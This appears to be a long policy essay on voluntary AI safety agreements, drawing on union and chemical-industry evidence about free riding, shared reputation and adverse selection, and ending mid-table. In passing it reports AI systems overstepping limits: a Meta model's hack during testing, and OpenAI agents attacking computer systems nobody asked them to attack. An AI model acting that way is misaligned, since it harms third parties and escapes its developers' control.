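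Companies that join a voluntary AI agreement are highly exposed to careless rivals because the agreement can't keep those rivals out of any market. By contrast, when the European Union required lead-free solder in electronics, manufacturers that complied had little to fear from those that didn't, because the others couldn't sell there.

Companies could build more trust by disclosing their safety spending and developing tests together, but their unreleased models remain hard to check. Safety agreements do produce shared benefits, but it is hard for a company to turn these into sales because customers mostly can't tell which companies are careful.

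The shared downside is the most promising of the five. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear power companies set up and funded their own safety inspectorate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one AI developer's carelessness could also devastate its whole industry. But it expects companies to take too little care anyway, because most of the losses would fall on the careless company's competitors.

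Outsiders can also weaken this motive. Suppose a third company is going to cause a disaster that reduces the payoffs of the other two companies by 2 each, whatever they do. Since being careful doesn't change that loss, each still needs to believe there is a two-thirds chance that the other will be careful. Fear of a disaster encourages companies to cooperate only if their cooperation can help prevent it.

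### What the union record can predict

Based on the union record, an AI agreement that can't make outsiders contribute will probably include fewer companies, or require less of them, than one that can. The record doesn't show how large the difference would be.

The larger loss for unions was in workplaces without a contract. This suggests that an AI agreement could fail because new companies grow up outside it or because members never start joint safety projects.

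Unions lost members but largely kept their standards. Union density in the private sector fell from 16.5% in 1983 to 7.4% in 2006, while by Hirsch's estimates the pay advantage of the remaining members shrank much less, from about 28% in 1984 to 21% in 2006. But union members vote on contracts whose costs fall mostly on employers, whereas the Forum's members are AI companies that write its rules and also bear the cost of following them. They can avoid losing members by weakening the rules, so the Forum is more likely to fail through weak rules than through lost members.

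The union evidence can't show how much or how quickly an AI agreement will weaken. A one-point fall in union coverage, for example, is an average over thousands of workplaces, most of which have little effect on the others. The Forum has six members, so one departure would remove a sixth of them, and the effect would depend heavily on which company left. Union membership also declined over decades, as old contracts expired and new workers replaced those who retired, whereas an AI company could drop a safety practice before its next release.

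## How outsiders gain or lose from an industry's reputation

A **reputation spillover** is a change in trust in one company caused by another company's conduct. People who read about an accident at one AI company may think worse of all of them, and people who trust one company's precautions may worry less about the rest. These spillovers can affect xAI even though no contract connects it to the Frontier Model Forum, unlike nonmembers covered by a union contract.

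The chemical industry has the most useful record of how an industry's reputation affects outsiders. Its American trade association started a voluntary safety program after a 1984 disaster, and researchers have measured what happened to members, outsiders and pollution.

### Why one company's accident hurts its rivals

Customers, regulators and neighbors see a company's products and occasional accidents, but they usually can't see how well it manages its risks. So an accident at one company makes them suspect every company that makes similar things in similar ways. In 2002 Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called an industry's shared reputation a "reputation commons", because any one company can damage it for the rest, much as one boat can overfish a shared sea.

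*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) gives several examples of one company's problems hurting others in its industry. News of contaminated spinach hurt sales of all salad products. When a drug company recalled a product, a portfolio of 50 rivals' shares fell by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company issuing the recall.

In the six-firm example, a careful firm spends 10 on safety, and every firm gains 3 as a result. Suppose this benefit comes entirely from customers, who would pay a firm 18 more a year if they knew it was careful. They can't tell which firms are careful, but they know roughly how many are. If three of the six are, customers think each firm has an even chance of being careful and pay it 9 more. If a fourth firm becomes careful, they pay each firm 12 more. The fourth firm has then spent 10 to gain 3, while its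 five rivals have gained 15 in total. If customers could identify the careful firms, the fourth firm would have gained 18 and would have had reason to be careful without an agreement.

### Bhopal and Responsible Care

On December 3, 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Other chemical companies soon treated the disaster as their problem too. A vice president of Dow Chemical later said that companies had learned from Bhopal that even the best safety record wouldn't protect them from someone else's accident.

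Favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). The industry's own polls found that people didn't distinguish between companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. Safety codes tend to appear in industries like this. Nash found that trade associations had imposed environmental codes only where citizens and government thought an industry lacked self-control, couldn't be trusted or was inherently unsafe.

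The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on subjects from pollution to emergency planning with local residents. One weakness was that the codes required a company to work on reducing its waste, for example, but let it decide by how much. The Frontier Model Forum's rule on delaying releases has the same weakness.

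Members of Responsible Care graded their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by their chief executive. The program did not require outside checks of these reports, and the association expelled no members in the program's first decade.

The program survived even though only 130 of roughly 1,500 chemical firms took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996. But many participants were large, and together the participants owned about a third of the industry's plants.

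### Who gained in the stock market

Barnett and King tested whether Responsible Care had reduced spillovers. They collected 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. They then compared the share prices of 735 other companies with chemical operations, over the five days after each accident, with what movements in the whole stock market would have predicted. If investors expected an accident to bring lost sales or tougher rules for everyone, those shares should have fallen.

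An average accident, which injured three or four workers, lowered the responsible company's share price by about 1.4%. Before Bhopal, it also lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Their loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible after the program began.

The figure for the years before Bhopal is the least reliable, because only about 4% of the observations come from that period. Barnett and King also tested whether the later improvement came simply from fading memories of Bhopal. They added the time since the disaster to their analysis, but it explained little.

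The program seems to have worked by making members' accidents less alarming. Before it began, an accident at a member of the trade association lowered other firms' share prices by about 0.8 percentage points more than one at a nonmember did. Afterward, it lowered them slightly less. Joining therefore protected a company's rivals from its own accidents, but members' shares were no better protected than nonmembers' when another company had an accident.

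Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, used ten years of data on the chemical industry. Most firms gained financially when the industry's self-regulation program began, and nonmembers gained considerably more than members. Lenox concluded that firms took part to sustain a generally useful program, rather than to get a benefit reserved for participants.

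Members may still have gained a benefit that nonmembers did not share. Chemical companies' share prices became more volatile after Bhopal, and once the program existed, only members' prices steadied.

Olson's idea of the large member partly explains why a company would join on these terms. King and Lenox found that firms were more likely to join if they were large, concentrated on chemicals or had a well-known name, measured by asking business students which companies they recognized. Dow and DuPont had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that they could gain from joining even while hundreds of small firms contributed nothing. Large chemical companies also buy from smaller ones and could have pressed them to take part, but Barnett and King knew of only a few anecdotes of this happening.

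### Whether members polluted less

Investors may have worried less about chemical companies without the companies becoming any cleaner. To check whether they did become cleaner, King and Lenox used the emissions reports that federal law required from plants above a certain size, whether or not their owners belonged to the program. They studied 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size that made similar products.

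Dirtier firms were more likely to be members. After joining, they cut pollution no faster than nonmembers, and in some analyses they cut it more slowly. This gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox accounted for lasting differences between firms, so their study is better evidence that the program failed to help than that it did harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

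The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over those years. Improvement sped up after 1990, but mainly among nonmembers. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, the program did more to reduce pollution by nonmembers than by members.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher verdict. Companies might have joined because they were already struggling to cut pollution and wanted help, in which case slow progress would have led them to join, rather than resulted from joining. To account for this, they looked for factors that affected a company's decision to join but had no direct effect on the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure forced Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining would become cheaper for the whole company, but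 its plant in Louisiana would have no new reason to pollute less.

In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants whose owners hadn't joined. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equaled almost four years of that decline. The exact size of the increase is uncertain. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which covered fewer plants, found no average reduction among members, and increases of 7% to 9% in only some versions of the analysis.

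Pollution is only one part of safety, and probably not the part that affects reputation most. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the cost of accidents in the American chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Members could have become better at preventing accidents, or at explaining them to local residents, while polluting as much as before.

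All of these pollution results also describe the program before 2002, when it began to require outside certification. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) call reliance on such old data the debate's main weakness. Some later evidence is more encouraging. King, Lenox and Ann Terlaak found that participants had become more likely to have management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. This change is hard to credit to certification alone, because the program also got new leaders, who reportedly disciplined some lax members.

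### Free riders on the inside

**Adverse selection** is the tendency of the worst performers to join a scheme whose reputation they can use without meeting its standard. Unlike a free-riding outsider, such a company joins and pays dues, but it avoids the expense of meeting the standard.

Membership can be most valuable to companies that expect accidents. King and Lenox compare it to insurance because, after an accident, a member can point to the industry's code as evidence that it wasn't negligent. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox also criticized Responsible Care for costing its members little and having no way to enforce its rules.

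Suppose customers in the six-firm industry can see only which firms belong to a safety program. They pay outsiders nothing extra. They would pay a member 18 extra if they were sure it was careful, and a smaller premium if only some members are careful. Dues are 0.5, and being careful costs 10. The three careful firms belong, and the three careless ones are deciding whether to join.

| Careless firms that join | Customers pay each member | Each careful member's gain | Each careless member's gain |
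|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 7.5 | – |
| 1 | 13.5 | 3 | 13 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 0.3 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 9 | −1.5 | 8.5 |

A careless firm gets nothing by staying out, so all three careless firms join. The careful members then lose money and would do better to leave or stop being careful. If the careless firms had stayed out, each careful firm would have kept its 7.5.

Offering members more benefits can therefore backfire. It draws in free riders, as intended, but unless someone checks what new members do, it also makes the program's name less valuable to the companies that earned it.

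Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, uses the term "loners" for companies that behave well but don't join a consortium. They may already have their own safety program or not want to be associated with the worst members. Whether a company joins is therefore only weak evidence of how careful it is.

Expelling members that break the rules could discourage careless companies from applying. In 2003, Lenox and Nash compared four trade-association programs, using a sample of more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier firms were more likely than cleaner ones to join at least one of the programs, but less likely to join another. The programs that avoided disproportionately attracting dirtier firms had a history of expelling members that didn't comply, and the less successful programs had no such history.

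Lenox and Nash offered this as a likely explanation, but four programs are too few to prove it. The industries differed in other ways, and expelling a dirty company may be easier when most members are clean. Still, the result makes sense, because a company that joined only for the program's good name would lose that benefit if it were expelled.

The Frontier Model Forum shows no obvious adverse selection. xAI, the brand that fell furthest in Morning Consult's survey, hasn't joined. This may be because membership currently does little for a company's public image. If customers or courts began to treat membership as proof of good practice, careless developers would have more reason to apply.

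### Do AI companies share a reputation?

The evidence that AI companies share a reputation is thin and mixed. Most of the leading AI brands in Morning Consult's survey lost trust together, as we would expect if they shared a reputation. But trust in Gemini rose, so people apparently distinguish between brands to some extent.

Neither result shows that one company's conduct changed trust in another. Fear of losing jobs to AI, for example, could have reduced trust in most brands at once without any spillover between them. A better test would ask people about several companies shortly before and after an incident at one of them.

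The closest AI equivalent of a chemical accident so far is the hack by Meta's model during testing. The wider concern that followed suggests the incident also affected how people saw Meta's rivals, but it doesn't show that they lost customers or investors.

Barnett and King's method would be hard to use here. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have large businesses outside AI, so a small loss of trust in AI might not show up in their share prices. Anthropic's shares have traded only since November 2026.

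AI companies might also benefit from a rival's accident by winning over its customers. Suppose an accident at one company reduces each rival's profit by 5 because people trust the whole industry less, but adds 3 because some customers switch. Each rival is 2 worse off, so it has some reason to help prevent the accident. If customers learn to tell the companies apart, and the loss from reduced trust falls to 1, each rival instead gains 2 from the accident. Better information would reward careful companies, but it could also give them less reason to help competitors become safer.

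Weak spillovers today are also a poor guide to what would follow a disaster. An accident at one chemical company did little damage to others before Bhopal and several times as much afterward. The effect was more extreme in nuclear power, where as of 2008 American regulators had not approved a new plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. AI companies could likewise fail to see that they share a reputation until a disaster at one of them ruins it.

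### What a careful company would have to show

A careful AI company might not need a consortium if it could earn its own good reputation. This is plausible even if some customers don't notice the care it takes. In the six-firm example, suppose half of a firm's business comes from customers who can tell whether it is careful. By becoming careful, the firm would gain 9 from them and 1.5 from the rest, for a total of 10.5, slightly more than the 10 it spends.

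But companies have trouble proving that they are careful. Lenox points out that one company's environmental figures mean little if its competitors publish nothing to compare them with. Disclosure can even hurt a company, because activists may target the one whose faults they can see and ignore its secretive rivals. An AI company that published a frank account of a failed safety test would run the same risk.

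Membership in a consortium could instead serve as proof that a company is careful. According to Barnett and King, this requires that joining be too expensive for careless companies but worthwhile for careful ones, and that customers or others be able to reward or punish individual companies. Usually, someone independent must also check that members follow the rules. The second condition is partly met, because AI customers can often switch to another developer. The first is not, because the Forum's small fee and loose rules wouldn't keep out a careless frontier developer.

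To judge AI companies for themselves, buyers would need to know which dangerous abilities each company tested for, what it found, and whether it changed or delayed a release as a result. They would also need a record of accidents and near misses. Every developer, including those outside the consortium, would have to report this information in the same way, and someone other than the developer would have to check it. Indexes of how well models refuse harmful requests cover only a small part of this information.

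King and Lenox found that members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program were dirtier than average. They could discover this only because the law required nonmembers to report their emissions too. They wrote that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

Even well-informed customers might not pay for every kind of safety. A bank buying a chatbot cares whether it leaks account details, but has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is harder for a stranger to use to build a weapon. A developer could therefore earn an excellent reputation for protecting its customers while doing little to protect everyone else.

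A company's good reputation with customers wouldn't necessarily help it with the government. When American officials couldn't tell which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, they charged all chemical producers a fee for the cleanup.

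## What has happened to AI safety agreements so far

AI companies have signed at least five prominent safety agreements since 2023. None has a known penalty for a company that breaks it, and only Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have signed all five.

| Agreement | Signers | Notable absentees | Main duties | Checks | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | 16 companies by July 2024, including all six Forum members, Nvidia and Apple | xAI | Test models, share information about risks, guard against theft, report publicly | None | None |
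| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies at first and 20 later, including all six Forum members, xAI, Nvidia and China's Zhipu | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Publish a safety policy with risk limits, and don't build or release a model that would exceed them | Companies report on themselves | None |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 29, 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft | Set up four layers of safety control | An outside auditor and a committee of the company's board | None |
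| Paris Call (November 9, 2026) | Nine or ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI | Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI | Disclose known risks, be able to shut models down, share warnings | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" | None |
| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | Unclear; early reports named only some signers | Build safe, honest models that stay under human control | None announced | None announced |

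The Seoul commitments, which companies made at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, contain the strictest promise. Each company agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risk below certain limits, but it chooses those limits and judges for itself whether it has stayed within them. Companies had to publish their policies by February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with a published policy that year, so roughly eight of the 20 signers had missed the deadline.

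None of the 2026 agreements has a comparable rule about when to stop. Under the Paris Call, developers must be able to shut down the models they control, even during training. But the signers agreed on no shared risk limits, so they have no common rule for when to shut a model down (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

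In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers promise to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could keep that promise by carrying on as before. Accounts differ on who signed. The Dutch government lists nine companies and nine countries, while Stanciuc counted ten companies, including Japan's Sakana AI, and six countries. The US treasury secretary joined the discussion, but the United States didn't sign.

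The Dumfries House Principles are even vaguer. A British foundation drafted them as a result of a meeting King Charles III held in Scotland. Their aims include protecting the environment and respecting human dignity, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, which says it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

### The White House Accord

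Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the main author of the White House Accord. According to Stan, the idea came from a conversation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. Zuckerberg sent a draft to other executives before they had lunch with President Trump the following week, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Zuckerberg described the result as an accord "that the whole industry could come to".

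An agreement meant for everyone has to be acceptable to the least willing company. Even so, Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the Accord, though Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, while xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord but don't belong to the Forum, so neither list by itself shows which companies are willing to cooperate.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company should set up:

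1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, as well as models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
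4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of the others.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It creates no legal requirements, though its text says laws might eventually make sense. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which the Frontier Model Forum already does. If they follow through, companies could end up writing standards without Amazon and Microsoft.

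The original text had no dates. On December 3, the White House announced some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. It will also "aim" to have held a board committee meeting by then to review its compliance. (The announcement lists SpaceX rather than xAI, which is now part of it.)

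These dates make it easier to catch a company that does nothing, such as one that hasn't hired an auditor by New Year. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies write their own minimum standards. LaCasse reports that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

### Whether companies kept their 2023 promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether companies had kept the 2023 White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays people who report flaws in its AI systems. A company earned a point for each question if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 76% of the 480 answers,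 and settled the rest with their coauthors.

The average score was 53%. The table shows ten of the 16 companies.

| Company | Score | Signed | Forum member |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Google | 77% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Amazon | 67% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | July 2023 | Yes |
| IBM | 53% | September 2023 | No |
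| Nvidia | 50% | September 2023 | No |
| Inflection | 37% | July 2023 | No |
| Apple | 13% | July 2024 | No |

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the early signers did better because the promises were closer to what they already did. Forum members averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%.

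These two comparisons are almost the same, because all six Forum members were among the seven early signers. The seventh, Inflection, scored below the later group's average. Inflection is only one company, but its score suggests that signing early mattered less than whatever Forum members have in common.

The 33-percentage-point gap between Forum members and the other companies doesn't show that the Forum made its members more careful. Members are the largest developers of frontier models and publish the most about them, while some of the other companies, such as Salesforce and Palantir, mainly build products for businesses. Membership itself also earned companies a point on one question about sharing information on risks, but that accounts for only about three percentage points of the gap.

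Companies did best on promises that also helped them sell their products. All 16 reported what their models can do, but 11 scored zero on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had arranged to share nonpublic information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

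A low score may reflect secrecy rather than neglect. Companies had promised to report publicly on only some of these matters, and a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them. Scores may also overstate what companies did. Those that make no audio or image models got full marks for labeling AI-generated media because they had nothing to label. All 16 companies earned a point for belonging to a forum for sharing information because they had joined a government consortium, whether or not they shared anything there.

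The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. The White House did not set up any monitoring, and a company that would have hired outside testers anyway got the same credit as one that hired them because it had signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be specific, fit the kind of company making them and let the public check the results. The Accord does better than the 2023 commitments on the first two, because it has dates and applies only to companies that train and deploy frontier models. The public can still check little, because the auditors' reports go to each company's board.

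The Future of Life Institute, an outside group, also gave AI companies low grades. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI got a D. Meta also got a D, despite belonging to the Frontier Model Forum.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The three top-ranked companies in that index have all written into their own safety policies that they may do less if others do less.

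In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that loosening its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to them. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

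Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 calls the safety of frontier AI a global public good and explains that some precautions do little for society unless the whole field takes them. It says the company's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether organizations "across the field adopt similar protocols".

Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar exception in a footnote. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

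In February 2026, Anthropic went further and rewrote the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. TIME reported that the company had dropped its central 2023 promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to commit alone while competitors raced ahead.

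There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If a freely available model already gives good instructions for making a weapon, a criminal will use that one, and strict safeguards on a second model mostly inconvenience honest customers. The argument is weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, because a second uncontrolled model adds danger no matter how careless the first developer was.

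The clauses also give the least careful company a lot of influence. Suppose a company's safeguards rate 8 out of 10, and a rival releases an equally capable model with safeguards that rate 2. A rule to stay more protective than the rival would let the first company drop to 3. OpenAI's other conditions might prevent so large a drop, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

This clause resembles the lapse clause in the six-firm example, but it works less well as a threat. An outsider has no reason to change course if it places little value on other companies' safety work or doesn't believe its own conduct will affect that work. Companies also revise these policies often, so a rival can't count on the current wording still being there when it matters.

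### The attempt to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies were close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow development deliberately.

The employees described a collective action problem. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. One signer, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

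On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if this rival's accident had happened to them. Dow's executives had drawn a similar lesson from Bhopal.

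The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support because of antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

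Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. The other two depended on other people.

Endorsements followed within hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed to be worked out.

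Most of this required no sacrifice from the endorsers. Altman went furthest. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators and didn't need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. He also said OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know the whole thing was a bid to shape regulation in their favor.

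The White House Accord, the first joint document after these endorsements, came 17 days later. Four of its six signers were the companies whose leaders had just backed a slower pace, but it sets no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead while the companies police themselves. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". OpenAI announced a range of more autonomous products the same day.

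On November 30, in a second part to the essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic would also hold back new frontier models from general release until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

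OpenAI has been less specific. It told Axios in late November that new safety requirements could slow its releases, but it didn't say which models or for how long. It also published a statement on keeping people in control of AI around the time of Amodei's second essay. Neither statement amounted to a matching delay.

Anthropic's six-week delay may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that the median postponement would be two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research during the delay, so it can start training in January with better methods. Other companies are also free to continue their own work.

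The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, and nobody can check such a model against past delays of this kind. The estimate also covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. For example, six weeks of security work could be worth a lot more than three days if it stops someone from stealing the AI model. A company that delays at its own expense also gives its rivals some reason to believe it would keep a joint promise, although they can't easily see when Anthropic starts training.

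### Developers a few months behind

Even if all the Forum's members slowed down, other developers might not. The most immediate pressure comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, estimated on December 3 that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, from Amazon, was about six months behind, so open-weight competition doesn't come only from outside the Forum.

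The gap depends on what is measured. In October the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, where losing a short lead could be particularly dangerous.

Open-weight models create two problems for a safety agreement. Customers who don't want to wait for a delayed model can switch to an open-weight one. And once a model's weights are public, users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall it. The signers of the Paris Call, including the open-weight developer Mistral, acknowledged this danger but promised nothing specific about it. They said that efforts to address it should preserve the benefits of open models for research.

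Amodei argues that if democratic countries slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead and threaten national security. Raschka's figure would put that lead at about three months. If every leading closed developer paused for six weeks while open-weight developers kept their usual pace, half of that lead would be gone.

This is probably too pessimistic, for two reasons. First, the comparison covers only publicly available models, and the leading companies have stronger ones they haven't released, so their real lead is longer. Second, followers depend partly on leaders. A developer that trains on a stronger model's outputs will improve more slowly if that model stops improving or its owner keeps it private.

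But a company can lose money from a shrinking lead well before the lead disappears. A customer may pay a high price for a model that is six months ahead of a free one, and much less for a model that is six weeks ahead. Members might therefore abandon a slowdown long before it threatened national security.

### How much outsiders explain

The best evidence that competition weakens safety commitments is in the companies' own policies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all reserved the right to do less in response to what others do, and Kaplan cited competition as a reason for dropping Anthropic's 2023 promise. Companies have an interest in blaming rivals for a change that also suits them, but the explanation fits their incentives.

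However, Anthropic's closest competitors in 2026, OpenAI and Google, are also in the Forum. A company's fear of falling behind a fellow member is a different problem from free riding by nonmembers, and recruiting xAI, or even every Chinese developer, wouldn't remove that fear.

The response to Anthropic's delay suggests that the leading AI companies are slowing down less than competition from outsiders would allow. The best open-weight model was three months behind, so all of them could have paused for six weeks without it overtaking them. Only Anthropic announced such a pause. It is early to judge, since the others had less than a week to respond by early December, and some may delay a model without announcing it.

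Anthropic's decision also conflicts with the simplest version of the free-rider argument, in which no company accepts a burden that its rivals won't share. Anthropic had its own reasons for the decision. The delay may have done it little harm, if the forecast of two to three days is about right. A reputation for caution may help it attract staff and business customers, and it had just listed its shares, after warning investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose catastrophic risks.

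Politics explains most of the new agreements. The Center for American Progress traces the government's involvement to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had formidable hacking abilities. In June the administration used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market, and in early August it finalized but didn't publish a voluntary framework for frontier developers. By September, with the midterm elections less than two months away, members of Congress were pleading with the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

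If the Accord helped hold off tougher laws, Amazon and Microsoft benefited without signing. This free riding is mild, because both companies have made other commitments, and it didn't stop the six signers from going ahead. Meta delayed joining the government's voluntary reviews in June but wrote the Accord in September. The political risk had changed in between, without any change in the outsiders.

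The weak record on the 2023 commitments also has little to do with nonmembers. A company that doesn't explain how it protects its model weights is probably worried about theft or embarrassment. It would be only slightly more willing to publish a list of the ways its model is unsafe if xAI did the same, because critics would then have another company to compare it with.

AI safety agreements have multiplied and gained signers, which is evidence that outsiders' free riding is not destroying them. The 2023 commitments grew from seven companies to 16, and the Seoul commitments from 16 to 20. xAI never signed the 2023 commitments but joined both the Seoul commitments and the Accord. In August, the government discussed its voluntary framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that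 smaller AI labs were unhappy about being left out.

Outsiders that want to join must expect some benefit from membership, such as a say in the rules or better standing with the government. But they may also expect membership to require little of them. Companies have readily signed promises like the Dumfries House Principles, which they can sign in an afternoon without changing anything they do. None has publicly promised to match Anthropic's delay, which would have meant waiting six weeks.

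## Benefits reserved for members

Olson thought that many large lobbying groups survived by also selling something else. American farmers joined the Farm Bureau partly to buy its insurance, and their dues paid for its lobbying whether or not they cared about it. An AI safety consortium could fund shared safety work in the same way if it offered something that outsiders couldn't get and that was worth more to a company than the net cost of joining, which was 7 in the six-firm example.

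Unions in northern Europe have done this on a large scale for generations.

### Unions that run unemployment insurance

In Sweden, Finland and Denmark, unemployment insurance is voluntary, and unions run most of the state-subsidized funds that provide it. This is called the Ghent system, after the Belgian city where it began. In Belgium, unions often pay out the benefits, though the government also has a large role. Norway has had compulsory insurance since 1938, which makes it a useful comparison with its neighbors.

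The table shows union density. The Nordic figures come from Kjellberg's *Den fackliga organisationsgradens förändringar i de nordiska länderna* (2026). The Belgian figure is an OECD estimate for 2023, cited by worker-participation.eu, a website on European labor relations.

| Country | Ghent system | 1993 | 2000 | 2010 | 2024 |
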